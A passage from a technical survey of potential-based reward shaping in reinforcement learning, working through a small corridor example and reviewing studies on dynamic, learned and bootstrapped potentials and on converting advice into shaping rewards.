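The two terms with γ add up to γ · max Q_B(s′, a′), because B's estimates in s′ are all higher than A's by Φ(s′). The terms −Φ(s) and −Q_A(s, a) add up to −Q_B(s, a). The result is B's error, so both agents change the entry by the same amount and the transition leaves the gap unchanged.

The agents also choose alike if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state. Greedy agents, which always take the action with the highest estimate, choose this way, as do agents that usually take that action and otherwise act at random. An agent that picks actions in proportion to their estimates does not, because adding 10 to estimates of 1 and 2 changes the odds from 1 to 2 to nearly even.

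For an agent that stores its estimates in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the table's starting values, and Wiewiora recommends doing that instead. The result extends to other temporal-difference methods and to eligibility traces. It does not carry over directly to neural networks, because their starting estimates can't be set one by one and each update also changes the estimates for other states.

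### Starting from the right values

If the potential is V*, the equivalent starting table already contains the optimal value of every state, and the agent only has to learn which actions are suboptimal. Correct steps in the corridor then earn 0 and wrong ones earn less, as shown earlier. Suppose a greedy agent starts with all estimates at 0 and breaks ties at random. The estimate for a step right stays at 0, and the estimate for a step left drops below 0 the first time the agent tries it. The agent therefore makes each of the four possible wrong moves at most once. Its first episode takes about 8 moves on average, compared with 20 without shaping.

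Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) prove in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that, in general, when Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward of an action is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others. Where outcomes depend on chance, individual rewards vary around these averages, so the agent may need to try an action many times before it can tell whether a low reward came from a poor choice or from chance.

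*Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021), which takes its potentials from planning programs' estimates of remaining cost, points out that even an exact estimate must be discounted to give the ideal potential. In the corridor, where the distances to the goal are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the designer gets V* by using γ^(distance − 1) as the potential.

Zou and colleagues call V* optimal for learning efficiency as well as for credit assignment, but their proof covers only the sign of the rewards. Müller and Kudenko used V* as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid and varied the agent's starting estimates. With all estimates at −1 or all at 1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With zeros it learned fast but took much longer to settle, because it could not distinguish actions it had never tried from those it knew to be optimal. A slightly pessimistic start solved this. (The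 paper prints the starting value as 0.01, but its explanation requires −0.01.)

Starting all estimates at −1 works badly in the corridor. Bumping into the wall in state 0 earns −0.073, which gives a target of −0.073 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.973. This is higher than −1, so the estimate for bumping rises above the estimate for stepping right, which the agent hasn't tried. A greedy agent will keep bumping, since the estimate settles at −0.729, still above −1. It will step right only through a random move. If all estimates start at 1 instead, the agent must try everything repeatedly until the estimates have come down.

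### What a misleading potential costs

Now suppose the designer gets the direction wrong and gives states 0 to 3 the potentials 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent then receives shaping rewards of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for stepping left from states 1, 2 and 3, and −1.2, −1.1 and −1 for stepping right from states 0, 1 and 2.

Suppose the agent happens to walk straight to the goal in its first episode, with a step size of 0.5. The equivalent agent, which receives no shaping and starts with a table of 3, 2, 1 and 0, is easiest to follow. The walk lowers its estimates for moving right in states 0, 1 and 2 to 2.4, 1.45 and 0.5, so the untried moves left now have higher estimates. In the second episode, the agent bumps into the wall five times before it tries moving right. It then steps straight back, and reaches state 2 only on its 33rd move. Each bump lowers the inflated estimate by only 5%, so the agent needs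 more than 100 moves to reach the goal again.

| Potentials of states 0 to 3 | Moves in the second episode |
|---|---|
| None | 13 on average |
| V* (0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1) | about 8 on average, at most 11 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 14 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | more than 100 |

The potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3 increase toward the goal but don't help here because they are too large. The agent initially expects a return of 3 from state 3, where the best possible return is 1. Reaching the goal for the first time lowers its estimate for finishing to 2, while its estimate for stepping back is still 3. In the second episode, it steps back from state 3 five times before it finishes.

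In all these cases, the agent will learn the optimal policy if it keeps exploring, but a bad potential can make learning very slow. Wiewiora warns that if the initial value estimates are below the optimal values, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic initial estimates keep this growth polynomial.

### Adding a constant to the potential

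The designer can change the agent's optimism without changing which states the potential favours by adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state. This changes the reward for each move before the last by −(1 − γ)c and the reward for the last move by −c.

If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, bumping into the wall in state 0 earns 0.4. A greedy agent that tries this first will never leave state 0. Adding c = 4 changes the potentials to 0, 1, 2 and 3. Bumping then earns nothing and stepping right earns 0.9, but the last move earns 4 less than before, so the agent delays entering the goal.

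Müller and Kudenko derived a rule for choosing the constant. When all estimates start at the same value Q₀, the first update raises an estimate only if the move's total reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. The constant should therefore put helpful moves above this threshold and all others below it. They tested the rule in a grid with γ = 0.95, a potential based on the exact distance to the goal, and five training runs per setting. When the only task reward came at the goal, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only with the constant that matched its starting estimates.

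In a second version of the task, every step gave a reward of −1. With starting estimates of 0, the rule lowered every potential by 20, which added 20 to the reward of the last move. The last move before a time limit also received this bonus, so some agents kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had run out of time. Runs with the recommended constant either converged very quickly or did not converge.

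They also tried constants with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on two small control tasks with ten training runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 for each step the pole stays up. The potential was higher the more upright the pole stood. Constants that lowered the reward of ordinary moves or left it unchanged gave faster learning and better policies than no shaping, while constants that raised it left performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, the agent rocks a car to climb out of a valley and loses 1 per step, and the potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably with only two settings. The better one raised the reward of each ordinary move by 1, exactly offsetting the step penalty, as the rule predicts. The same potential can help or ruin learning depending on the constant, even though the constant doesn't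 change how the potential ranks states.

### How far ahead the agent has to look

Laud, working with Gerald DeJong, measured the quality of a reward by its reward horizon, the smallest number of moves H such that an action that looks nearly best over the next H moves is also nearly best over the whole task. This has to hold only in states that a near-optimal policy visits.

Without shaping, the corridor has a reward horizon of 4, because an agent in state 0 that looks three moves ahead sees only zero rewards. With Φ = V* the horizon is 1, and Laud proves that this potential achieves a horizon of 1 in any task. The potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3 raise the horizon above 4. In state 3, finishing earns −2 at once, while stepping back postpones most of the loss, so an agent that looks fewer than 11 moves ahead prefers to step back.

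Laud also gives a learning algorithm whose running time depends on the number of states within the horizon instead of the total number of states. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the horizon. It grows more slowly in a grid, where at most 2H² + 2H + 1 squares lie within H moves, or 221 squares for a horizon of 10.

To see whether ordinary Q-learning also benefits, Laud used a 100-by-100 grid in which moves went astray 20% of the time. The agent started in one corner, lost 1 per move and earned about 645 at the opposite corner. To set the horizon, Laud divided the grid into bands H moves wide. States on the edge of a band had their true value as their potential, and all other states in the band had its lowest value. Learning slowed with each increase of H from 1 to 10. At a horizon of about 12, the agent took roughly 800,000 actions to learn a good policy, and at 34 it took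 about 3.5 million. At the maximum of 198, it learned barely faster than it did without shaping.

The trend was not entirely regular, since the curve for a horizon of 100 crossed those for 125 and 150. Wider bands also contain less information about V*, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the horizon from that of having less information. But it does show that good potentials can greatly speed learning. With Φ = V*, the agent came within a few hundred steps of the best possible performance after two million actions, even though its estimates had started at random values between −75 and 75. Without shaping, it needed about 19 million actions to learn a policy that reached the goal in under 5,000 steps.

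Laud also trained a simulated two-legged machine to walk as fast as possible, and reports that shaping let a conventional algorithm find a good gait efficiently despite the large number of states. One method in this experiment learns an estimate of progress that may change the optimal policy, so the walking results are weaker evidence for potential-based shaping than the grid results.

### What the proofs of faster learning assume

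*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves that a rough guess Ṽ at V* can reduce the experience an agent needs. The agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it, adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Ṽ scales these bonuses, so that the agent spends less effort on unpromising states, and caps the agent's estimate of each state's value.

If the guessed values are too low by at most a factor of β, the agent can ignore whole regions. Suppose a state has an optimal value of 0.8, and one action leads, without any reward, to a state with a guessed value of 0.4. With β = 1.5, the second state is worth at most 0.6. After enough visits, the agent stops taking that action and never again enters states it can reach only through that action. The number of visits needed is at most proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two values, here 0.8 −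 0.6 = 0.2. The main term in the bound on the agent's losses during training then depends on the number of states the agent cannot rule out using the guesses.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulated mazes. The gain was large when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on one side, because the guess ruled out the other side. It was much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, episodes of fixed length, a known task reward, and a guess that never falls below V* by more than the factor β. If the guess falls lower, the limit could rule out the correct action. The agent also never receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as a reward, so the theorem does not show that adding potential-based rewards to an ordinary algorithm gives the same benefit.

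An ordinary algorithm may fail to exploit even a perfect potential. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, observe that with Φ = V* the agent could act well by considering only the next reward, but its discount factor still makes it estimate the distant future. They therefore shorten the horizon explicitly. Given a guess h at the optimal values, the agent learns from the reward

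r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

with a discount factor of λγ, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent looks one move ahead and relies on h for everything after that. In state 2 of the corridor, with h = V* and λ = 0, moving right earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and moving left earns 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which are the true values of the two actions.

The shorter horizon reduces the experience the agent needs, but policy invariance no longer holds. With h set to 3, 2, 1 and 0 and λ = 0, the agent in state 2 earns 1.8 for moving left and nothing for moving right, and more training will not correct this. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise λ toward 1 during training. In a chain of ten states, they found that even a very poor policy could provide a useful h. The values of a policy that moved at random rose toward the right end of the chain, as V* did, and led to the optimal policy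 with λ at or below 0.5. The values of a short-sighted policy did not at λ = 0.5, even though that policy earned more from the starting state than the random one.

### When the agent has a good critic

Many policy gradient methods, including PPO, train a critic that predicts V and use r + γV(s′) − V(s) to estimate the advantage of the action just taken. If the critic is exact, the potential cancels out of this estimate, as it does out of the true advantage, and the policy receives the same update as without shaping. Shaping can therefore help these methods only while the critic is still wrong. For example, if an untrained critic predicts 0 everywhere, both moves from state 1 of the corridor get the same advantage estimate without shaping. With Φ = V*, the estimate is 0 for moving right and −0.154 for moving left. Shaping can also help an agent that uses full returns and no critic, because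 it subtracts Φ(s) from every return that follows state s. If Φ is close to V, this removes some of the chance variation, as subtracting a prediction does.

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues found that shaping did little to speed up learning for a simulated humanoid robot. They used PPO to train the robot to run at commanded speeds, and compared the task reward alone with two kinds of shaping that encouraged an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. Direct shaping rewarded the robot at every step for how well it met these aims, while potential-based shaping rewarded it for changes in the same quantities. They trained ten policies for each case, with 4,096 simulated robots collecting experience in parallel.

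All three cases reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. The version that rewarded changes learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, and the variance between its ten runs was 0.95, compared with 1.9 for direct shaping and 2.0 for the task reward alone. The two shaping methods differed more when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Direct shaping with large weights made the robot neglect the task, for instance by holding its body upright when running requires it to sway. The version that rewarded changes performed well over a much wider range of weights, which makes it easier to tune.

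The benchmark provides little evidence about delayed rewards because the task reward already depended on the robot's speed at every step. With immediate rewards and data from so many robots, the critic may have become accurate too quickly for shaping to matter much, though the study did not test this.

The shaping was also not strictly potential-based, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping reward after finding that training was unstable with it. Müller and Kudenko's analysis may explain the instability. When the potential is positive, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is negative unless the potential rises by more than a fraction (1 − γ)/γ of its current value, or about 1% at the robot's γ of 0.99. The robot made 100 decisions per second, so many improvements in its posture would have been too small to avoid a penalty.

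At this γ, leaving out the discount factor adds only 0.01 × Φ(next state) to the reward at each step, the same as direct shaping with a very small weight. For the upright body, that weight is 0.01 at the tuned setting and 0.1 at ten times that setting, compared with 5 in the direct version. The extra reward could therefore change the optimal policy in principle, but only slightly, which is consistent with how little the weights mattered.

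## Potentials that are learned or revised during training

A good potential resembles V*, but V* is unknown until the task is solved. Many methods therefore learn a potential from the agent's own experience or from other data, and some keep revising it while the agent trains. A potential that changes during training is called a dynamic potential. The proofs so far assumed a fixed one. Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent enters the state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. If Φ changes in between, the two amounts may no longer cancel.

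### A theorem for changing potentials

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that a changing potential still preserves the optimal policies if the shaping reward for each move is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. When the agent leaves a state, it has to give back the potential that the state had on arrival, even if the designer's program has revised that potential in the meantime.

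The proof is again a telescoping sum. Let Φ₀ be the potential function at the start, Φ₁ the one that applies when the agent arrives in s₁, and so on. The discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)] + γ[γΦ₂(s₂) − Φ₁(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ₃(s₃) − Φ₂(s₂)] + …

The intermediate potentials still cancel, because the two terms containing each one use its value from the same time. After T steps, γ^T Φ_T(s_T) − Φ₀(s₀) remains. The first term vanishes under the same conditions as for a fixed potential, such as when the potential is zero at terminal states.

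Two steps in the corridor show what happens when the times do not match. The potentials are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, and the agent walks from state 2 to the goal. While it is in state 3, the program lowers that state's potential from 3 to 1.

| Move | Shaping reward with matching times | Shaping reward with the latest potential |
|---|---|---|
| State 2 to state 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 |
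| State 3 to the goal | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Discounted total | 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 | 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 |

The first total is −Φ₀(2), as the theorem requires. In the second, the agent keeps an extra 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 1.8 just for being in state 3 when that state's potential fell, which is twice the 0.9 it can earn from the task. If the program had raised the potential from 3 to 5 instead, the agent would have lost 1.8 for making progress. A single error like this does no lasting harm, but a potential that never stops changing can keep producing such errors.

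According to Devlin and Kudenko, Laud had held that the potential must converge before the agent can. They tested whether an agent can learn while the potential keeps changing, using a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a state, the program gave that state a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the upper limit was the state's distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the 41-step route in both versions. They took longer than agents without shaping, as one would expect from potentials that contain no useful information.

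Random potentials did help in the earlier two-agent game with a safe and a risky branch, this time with the safe payoff lowered from 9 to 5. Without shaping, the agents learned to match on the risky branch, which earns 10, less than 10% of the time. With random potentials they did so more often, even when potentials of 35 to 50 made the −10 for a mismatch look attractive. Devlin and Kudenko attribute the improvement to changed exploration. The agents never settled on the mismatch, which is not an equilibrium. The improvement was a lucky result of this particular game, since the same potentials slowed learning in the maze.

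### Old transitions in a replay buffer

The theorem concerns the total reward along one trajectory, but an agent that bootstraps combines a reward from one time with a value estimate it may have learned at another. The mismatch can be especially large in algorithms such as DQN, which train on random samples of past transitions stored in a replay buffer.

Suppose the agent stored a move from state 2 to state 3 when these states had potentials of 2 and 3. The potentials have since fallen to 0.5 and 1, and the estimated value of finishing from state 3 has adjusted to 1 − 1 = 0. Under the current potentials, moving left from state 2 is worth 0.729 − 0.5 = 0.229, and moving right should be worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. When the algorithm trains on the old transition, it can treat the shaping reward in three ways.

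| Treatment of the old transition | Shaping reward | Resulting value of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the stored reward | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Recompute only the arrival term | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Recompute both terms | 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |

Recomputing only the arrival term makes moving left look better, because the old transition subtracts 2 for leaving the state while newer ones subtract 0.5. Keeping the stored reward gives the wrong value but happens to rank moving right above moving left. If both potentials had instead risen from 0 to their current values, the stored shaping reward would be 0, and moving right would appear to be worth 0, less than the 0.229 for moving left. Learned potentials often start at zero and rise, so this case is probably common.

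Recomputing both terms gives the correct value. Bahrpeyma points out that the agent then faces an ordinary static shaping problem until the next revision creates a different one. All of these problems have the same optimal policies as the original task, but that does not prove that an agent moving from one to the next will learn well.

By Wiewiora's result, a shaped agent that stores its estimates in a table behaves like an unshaped one whose estimates are higher by Φ(s). Raising a state's potential by 0.5 without changing the shaped agent's table therefore has the same effect as adding 0.5 to all of the unshaped agent's estimates for that state. This makes the state more attractive from neighbouring states until further experience corrects the estimates. Subtracting 0.5 from the shaped agent's estimates for that state at the same time would prevent this, but the revision would then have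 no effect on learning. A revised potential thus guides the agent by repeatedly raising or lowering its estimates, which can mislead it if the potential is poor.

Devlin and Kudenko prove that no choice of initial Q-values can reproduce the effect of a dynamic potential, because those values would have to account for revisions that depend on what happens later in training.

### Potentials that depend on the learner

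Some dynamic potentials follow a schedule that the designer fixes in advance. The shaping reward then depends only on the states and the time, so the designer can add time to the state and apply the usual theory. If the potential depends on how often the agent has visited each state, the enlarged state must include the visit counts. If it depends on the agent's value estimates, the enlarged state must include everything that determines how those estimates will change, such as the parameters of a neural network and the contents of the replay buffer.

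Bahrpeyma argues that a guarantee over such an enlarged state does not imply that the optimal policies of the original task are unchanged, and that designers should not claim it does. The telescoping sum still works for any sequence of potentials, whatever their source, as long as the times match and the final term vanishes, so all behaviours with the same start and the same initial potential collect the same total shaping reward.

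The sum does not prove that the agent will find a good policy. The usual convergence proofs for Q-learning assume that the rewards for a given action in a given state always come from the same distribution. When the potential is based on the agent's estimates, that distribution can change as the agent learns, so each method needs its own proof of convergence.

### A coarse value function

A rough value function can be useful early in training. Consider a corridor 100 steps long. With one estimate per state and one-step bootstrapping, the starting state's estimate first changes in the 100th successful episode. If the designer groups the states into ten cells of ten, the first cell's estimate first changes in the 10th successful episode. The cells are too coarse for a precise policy, but their values already show which way to go.

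Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, use this idea with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next. The agent learns a Q-table over a fine grid of states and, from the same experience, a value V for each cell of a coarser grid. When it moves from cell z to cell z′ after k steps, it updates

V(z) ← V(z) + α · [r + γ^k · V(z′) − V(z)]

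The coarse values serve as the potential for learning the fine ones. The designer only has to choose the cells, which is easy when the state consists of a few continuous measurements.

They tested the method on Mountain Car, with a reward of 1 for reaching the right hilltop and −1 for the left. The coarse learner ignored negative rewards. They divided the car's position and speed into finer and finer intervals and compared the total reward the agents collected during training, averaged over ten runs.

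| States in the fine grid | Episodes | Total reward without shaping | Total reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 1,600 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 10,000 | about 47,000 | 1,500 | about 7,200 |

The advantage grew with the number of states. The corridor calculation would predict much of this, since a finer grid slows the unshaped agent while the coarse grid stays easier to learn. The potential also did not require knowing where the goal was.

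Devlin and Kudenko list this method among those that their theorem justifies, but the algorithm as Grześ and Kudenko print it does not quite meet the theorem's condition, because it updates V(z) before subtracting it. Suppose the agent entered z when V(z) was 0, and after four steps moves on to a cell worth 0.5. With a step size of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, V(z) rises to 0.048, and the algorithm subtracts 0.048 from the agent's reward even though V(z) added nothing when the agent entered. The error is small and shrinks as the coarse values settle, so it is unlikely to explain the results. Saving the old value before the update and subtracting that instead would fix it. The printed algorithm also has no rule that sets the potential to zero at terminal states.

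A second method from the same paper learns a potential for R-max, which keeps its guarantee only if the potential never falls below the true values. The program plans in a model that starts with no walls or failed moves, so its initial values are optimistic, and it updates the model with the agent's observations. A few unlucky moves could make the model too pessimistic, so the program corrects it after 100 episodes in which no new action reaches the five trials R-max requires. For every action with fewer than five trials, it adds enough imaginary successful moves to bring the count to five.

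### Demonstrations

Recordings of someone doing the task can also provide a potential. One approach gives a state-action pair a higher potential the more similar it is to a pair in the recordings. If the demonstrator moved right in state 2 of the corridor, moving right in states 1 and 3 would also receive some potential, but less. Such a potential depends on the action, so the agent has to follow the rules for look-ahead or look-back advice. A poor demonstration may slow the agent down, but it does not limit the policy the agent can eventually learn, whereas it would if the agent only copied the demonstration.

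Recordings often show what happened without showing which actions caused it, as in a video. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) describes a method that learns a value function from observations alone and then trains agents in environments that the value function has not seen before. One version uses the learned value in place of the agent's own bootstrapped estimate. The paper warns that this may be too strong, because an agent that directly maximises a faulty value function can get stuck where that function is wrong. The paper therefore also tries the difference

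r = γV(next state) − V(current state)

which is the potential-based form. It appears there as the agent's reward, without a separate task reward. If every terminal state had a potential of zero, this reward alone would give all policies the same return, and the agent would have nothing to learn. The designer has to add a task reward or leave the learned value in place at the end of the episode. In the second case, the agent's return is γ^T V(s_T) − V(s₀), so it learns to end quickly in a state that looks valuable. This might be a sensible objective, but it depends entirely on the learned values being right.

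### Plans and reward machines

When a task has known stages, a program can compute a potential from a description of those stages. Planning programs often use STRIPS, a notation that describes each action by what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards. Earlier work generated potentials from such descriptions for a single agent, and *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Devlin and Kudenko, extends the approach to several agents. The simplest version finds a plan and gives each state a potential that rises with the number of completed steps.

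A reward machine describes the stages of a task as a small automaton. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for fetching a key and then opening a door. The machine has three states: no key, key, and door open. If we treat each change of stage as a single move with γ = 0.9, the values of these states are 0.9, 1 and 0, and the designer can use them as potentials. Before the agent has the key, each move that does not pick it up earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. Picking up the key earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. With the key, each move that does not open the door earns −0.1, and opening the door earns −1 from shaping and 1 from the task. The agent therefore receives a small penalty for each move that does not complete a stage, but the shaping gives it no information about where the key is.

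The values of these potentials change during an episode, but Bahrpeyma classifies the potentials as static because the function stays the same and only its input changes when the machine moves to its next state. The original theorem therefore covers them, provided the agent's state includes the machine's state. Such a potential becomes dynamic only if a program revises the plan or the values attached to the machine during training.

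### Experience from earlier tasks

An agent solving many related tasks can learn a potential from the first few and use it in the rest. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) introduced a version in which an agent learns to predict intermediate rewards on a series of easier tasks, then uses those predictions on harder ones. They illustrated it with the problem of moving a rod into position.

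Zou and colleagues try to learn V* itself. They train a neural network with two outputs, one for a state's value and one for the advantages of the actions. In each round of training, they sample several tasks, copy the shared parameters for each one, and make one Q-learning update to each copy. They then move the shared parameters so that their predictions come closer to those of the updated copies. After many rounds, the value output serves as the potential for a new task.

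The tasks must have the same states, but they can have different actions because the potential depends on the state alone. Zou and colleagues report faster learning on new tasks. They also transferred a potential learned with DQN, which chooses from a fixed list of actions, to DDPG, which handles continuous actions such as steering angles.

The potential can help more when the same states are good across tasks. The stated objective is to minimise the average squared distance from the tasks' optimal values. If the potential's input doesn't distinguish the tasks, the best potential for each state is the average of those values. Suppose the goal in the corridor is equally likely to be at either end. States 1, 2 and 3 have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 when the goal is on the right, and 1, 0.9 and 0.81 when it is on the left. The averages are 0.905, 0.9 and 0.905, which give the agent almost no guidance.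 If the state shows where the goal is, as a picture of a maze might, the network can learn a different value for each case.

The designer can also keep updating the value output while the agent solves the new task, and Zou and colleagues give a separate theoretical guarantee for this case. If the designer keeps the potential fixed, the original theorem is enough.

### An agent that shapes its own reward

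The agent's own current estimate of V* is always available. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use it directly, with the potential

Φ(s) = η · (largest current estimate Q(s, a) in state s)

where η is a setting that the designer chooses. The method needs no demonstrations, plans or earlier tasks, and it changes one line of an existing program. But the estimate contains nothing that the agent does not already know, so it is not obvious how the agent could gain from it.

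For an agent that learns only state values by one-step bootstrapping, the answer follows from a short calculation. With Φ = ηV, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Collecting terms gives

V(s) ← V(s) + α(1 + η) · [r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

This is the ordinary update with a step size of α(1 + η) instead of α, and with every reward divided by 1 + η. In the corridor with α = 0.5 and η = 0.5, the estimate for state 2 reaches 56% of its final value after two straight walks to the goal, compared with 25% without shaping. An unshaped agent with a step size of 0.75 also reaches 56%, because shaping this kind of learner with its own estimates speeds up learning only by increasing the step size.

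When the agent learns Q-values, the calculation produces one additional term, which lowers the estimates of actions that look worse than the best one. The value of each state eventually shrinks to V*/(1 + η), but the differences between actions stay the same. With η = 2, the values of the two actions in state 3 settle at 0.333 and 0.143 instead of 1 and 0.81. The gap is still 0.19, but it is now 57% of the state's value instead of 19%. This might help a neural network whose errors are roughly proportional to the size of the values it predicts. A larger step size alone would not bring this benefit.

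Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the estimates converge when η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The potential then settles at η/(1 + η) times V*. (The printed theorem omits the η in the numerator, but the proof includes it.) The upper limit on η is 0.053 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99. Within the proven range, the final potential is therefore never more than (1 − γ)/2 times V*, or half a percent of V* at γ = 0.99.

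The proof concerns an algorithm that replaces each estimate outright, which means α = 1. Shaping then makes the effective step 1 + η, so the estimates overshoot. In a task where the agent alternates between two states forever, the overshoot grows without limit once the step exceeds 2/(1 + γ), which exactly matches the theorem's limit on η. If the algorithm takes small steps, η can be much larger, up to about 9.5 in the same task with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

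This may explain why much larger values of η worked in the experiments. In a 7-by-7 grid with γ = 0.8, the proven limit is 0.11, but the estimates converged fastest at about three times that, taking roughly 20% fewer rounds of updates than without shaping. Adamczyk and colleagues also added the method to DQN on 40 Atari video games, with γ = 0.99 and values of η from 0.5 to 10. These values are about 100 to 2,000 times the limit, and the proof does not cover neural networks.

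With the best η for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and more than doubled in five of these, while shaping hurt performance in six. These figures overstate the benefit because each game had only five runs per setting, and the best of six noisy averages will often beat the baseline even if η has no effect. In a fairer comparison, with the same η in every game, the median score rose from about 45% to 60% of human level, with the best results at an η of about 2. The method also improved results with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, on a pendulum swing-up task. Negative values of η made performance worse.

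All the Atari runs used the same learning rate, so they cannot show whether DQN would have gained as much from a larger one. Given the calculation for state values, that is the most important comparison. DQN also keeps a second copy of its network, updated more slowly, to stabilise training. The researchers expected this copy to provide a steadier potential, but performance was much better with the faster network, which suggests that the speed of updating matters.

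The studies used different learners and tasks, so the table compares the methods' requirements and guarantees instead of the size of their gains.

| Source of the potential | What it needs | What is guaranteed | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse value function, as in Grześ and Kudenko | A coarser grouping of the states | Unchanged optimal policies once the potential settles and is zero at endings; before that, small errors from mismatched times | Mountain Car with up to 10,000 states |
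| Values from recordings, as in *Perceptual Values from Observation* | Observations of the task, without actions | Unchanged optimal policies if the potential is fixed, is zero at endings and accompanies a task reward | Environments not used to learn the values |
| Plan or reward machine | A description of the task's stages | Unchanged optimal policies if the state includes the current stage | Single agents and groups of agents, for plans |
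| Earlier tasks, as in Zou and colleagues | Many related tasks with the same states | Unchanged optimal policies if the potential is fixed; a separate result if it keeps adapting | New tasks, including a transfer from DQN to DDPG |
| The agent's own estimates, as in Adamczyk and colleagues | A value for η | Convergence in a table for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) | A small grid, 40 Atari games and a pendulum |

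## Making an arbitrary bonus safe

Much of the guidance a designer might want to give is not a difference of potentials. For example, an expert may know only that moving right is usually good. A curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, depends on what the agent has already seen. The converse of the 1999 theorem implies that adding such a bonus unchanged will alter the optimal policies in some environment. A safe method therefore has to change something, such as the bonus, how the agent chooses actions, or how long the bonus lasts.

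### Turning advice into a potential

Using an expert's advice directly as a potential can cancel the advice. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues used this example in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015) to argue that experts should be able to specify the bonus itself. They proposed a way to find a potential whose differences reproduce that bonus.

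The agent learns a second value function, Φ(s, a), alongside its ordinary one. This second function learns from the negative of the bonus, so for a given policy it settles where, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −bonus + γΦ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next. Rearranging gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = bonus

The left side is the shaping reward of look-ahead advice. Once Φ has converged, the agent therefore receives the original bonus on average, but in potential-based form.

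Look-ahead advice normally requires the agent to add the potential back when it chooses an action. Here the potential Φ is also dynamic, because it changes during training. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent only has to add back the initial value, Φ₀, so it adds nothing if Φ starts at zero.

One test of the method used a 20-by-20 grid with a reward in the far corner and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Agents that received the bonus directly got worse over 100 episodes, because they learned to keep collecting it without reaching the goal. Agents with the converted bonus learned much faster than agents without any bonus. In a pole-balancing task with a maximum of 10,000 steps and γ = 0.8, agents near the end of training balanced the pole for an average of 8,662 steps with the converted bonus, 6,357 with the direct bonus and 5,115 with none.

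### The error in the conversion

A conversion that reproduces the bonus exactly should also reproduce its faults. Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the proof that it does not. The proof adds up the shaping rewards from the first move of training, which leaves −Φ₀. But an agent choosing an action at a later time t can affect only future rewards, and the shaping rewards among these add up to −Φ_t(s, a), where Φ_t is the potential at time t. This potential is usually no longer zero, and it can differ between actions.

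In the corridor, suppose bad advice gives a bonus of 0.2 for stepping left from state 3, and the agent moves back and forth between states 3 and 2. The second value function converges to −1.053 for stepping left from state 3 and −0.947 for stepping right from state 2. The shaping reward is therefore 0.9 × (−0.947) + 1.053 = 0.2 for the step left and 0 for the step right, the same as the original bonus. From state 3, looping is worth 1.053, more than the 1 for finishing. Adding Φ₀ = 0 does not change these values. Adding the current potential reduces the value of looping to 0 and leaves finishing at 1.

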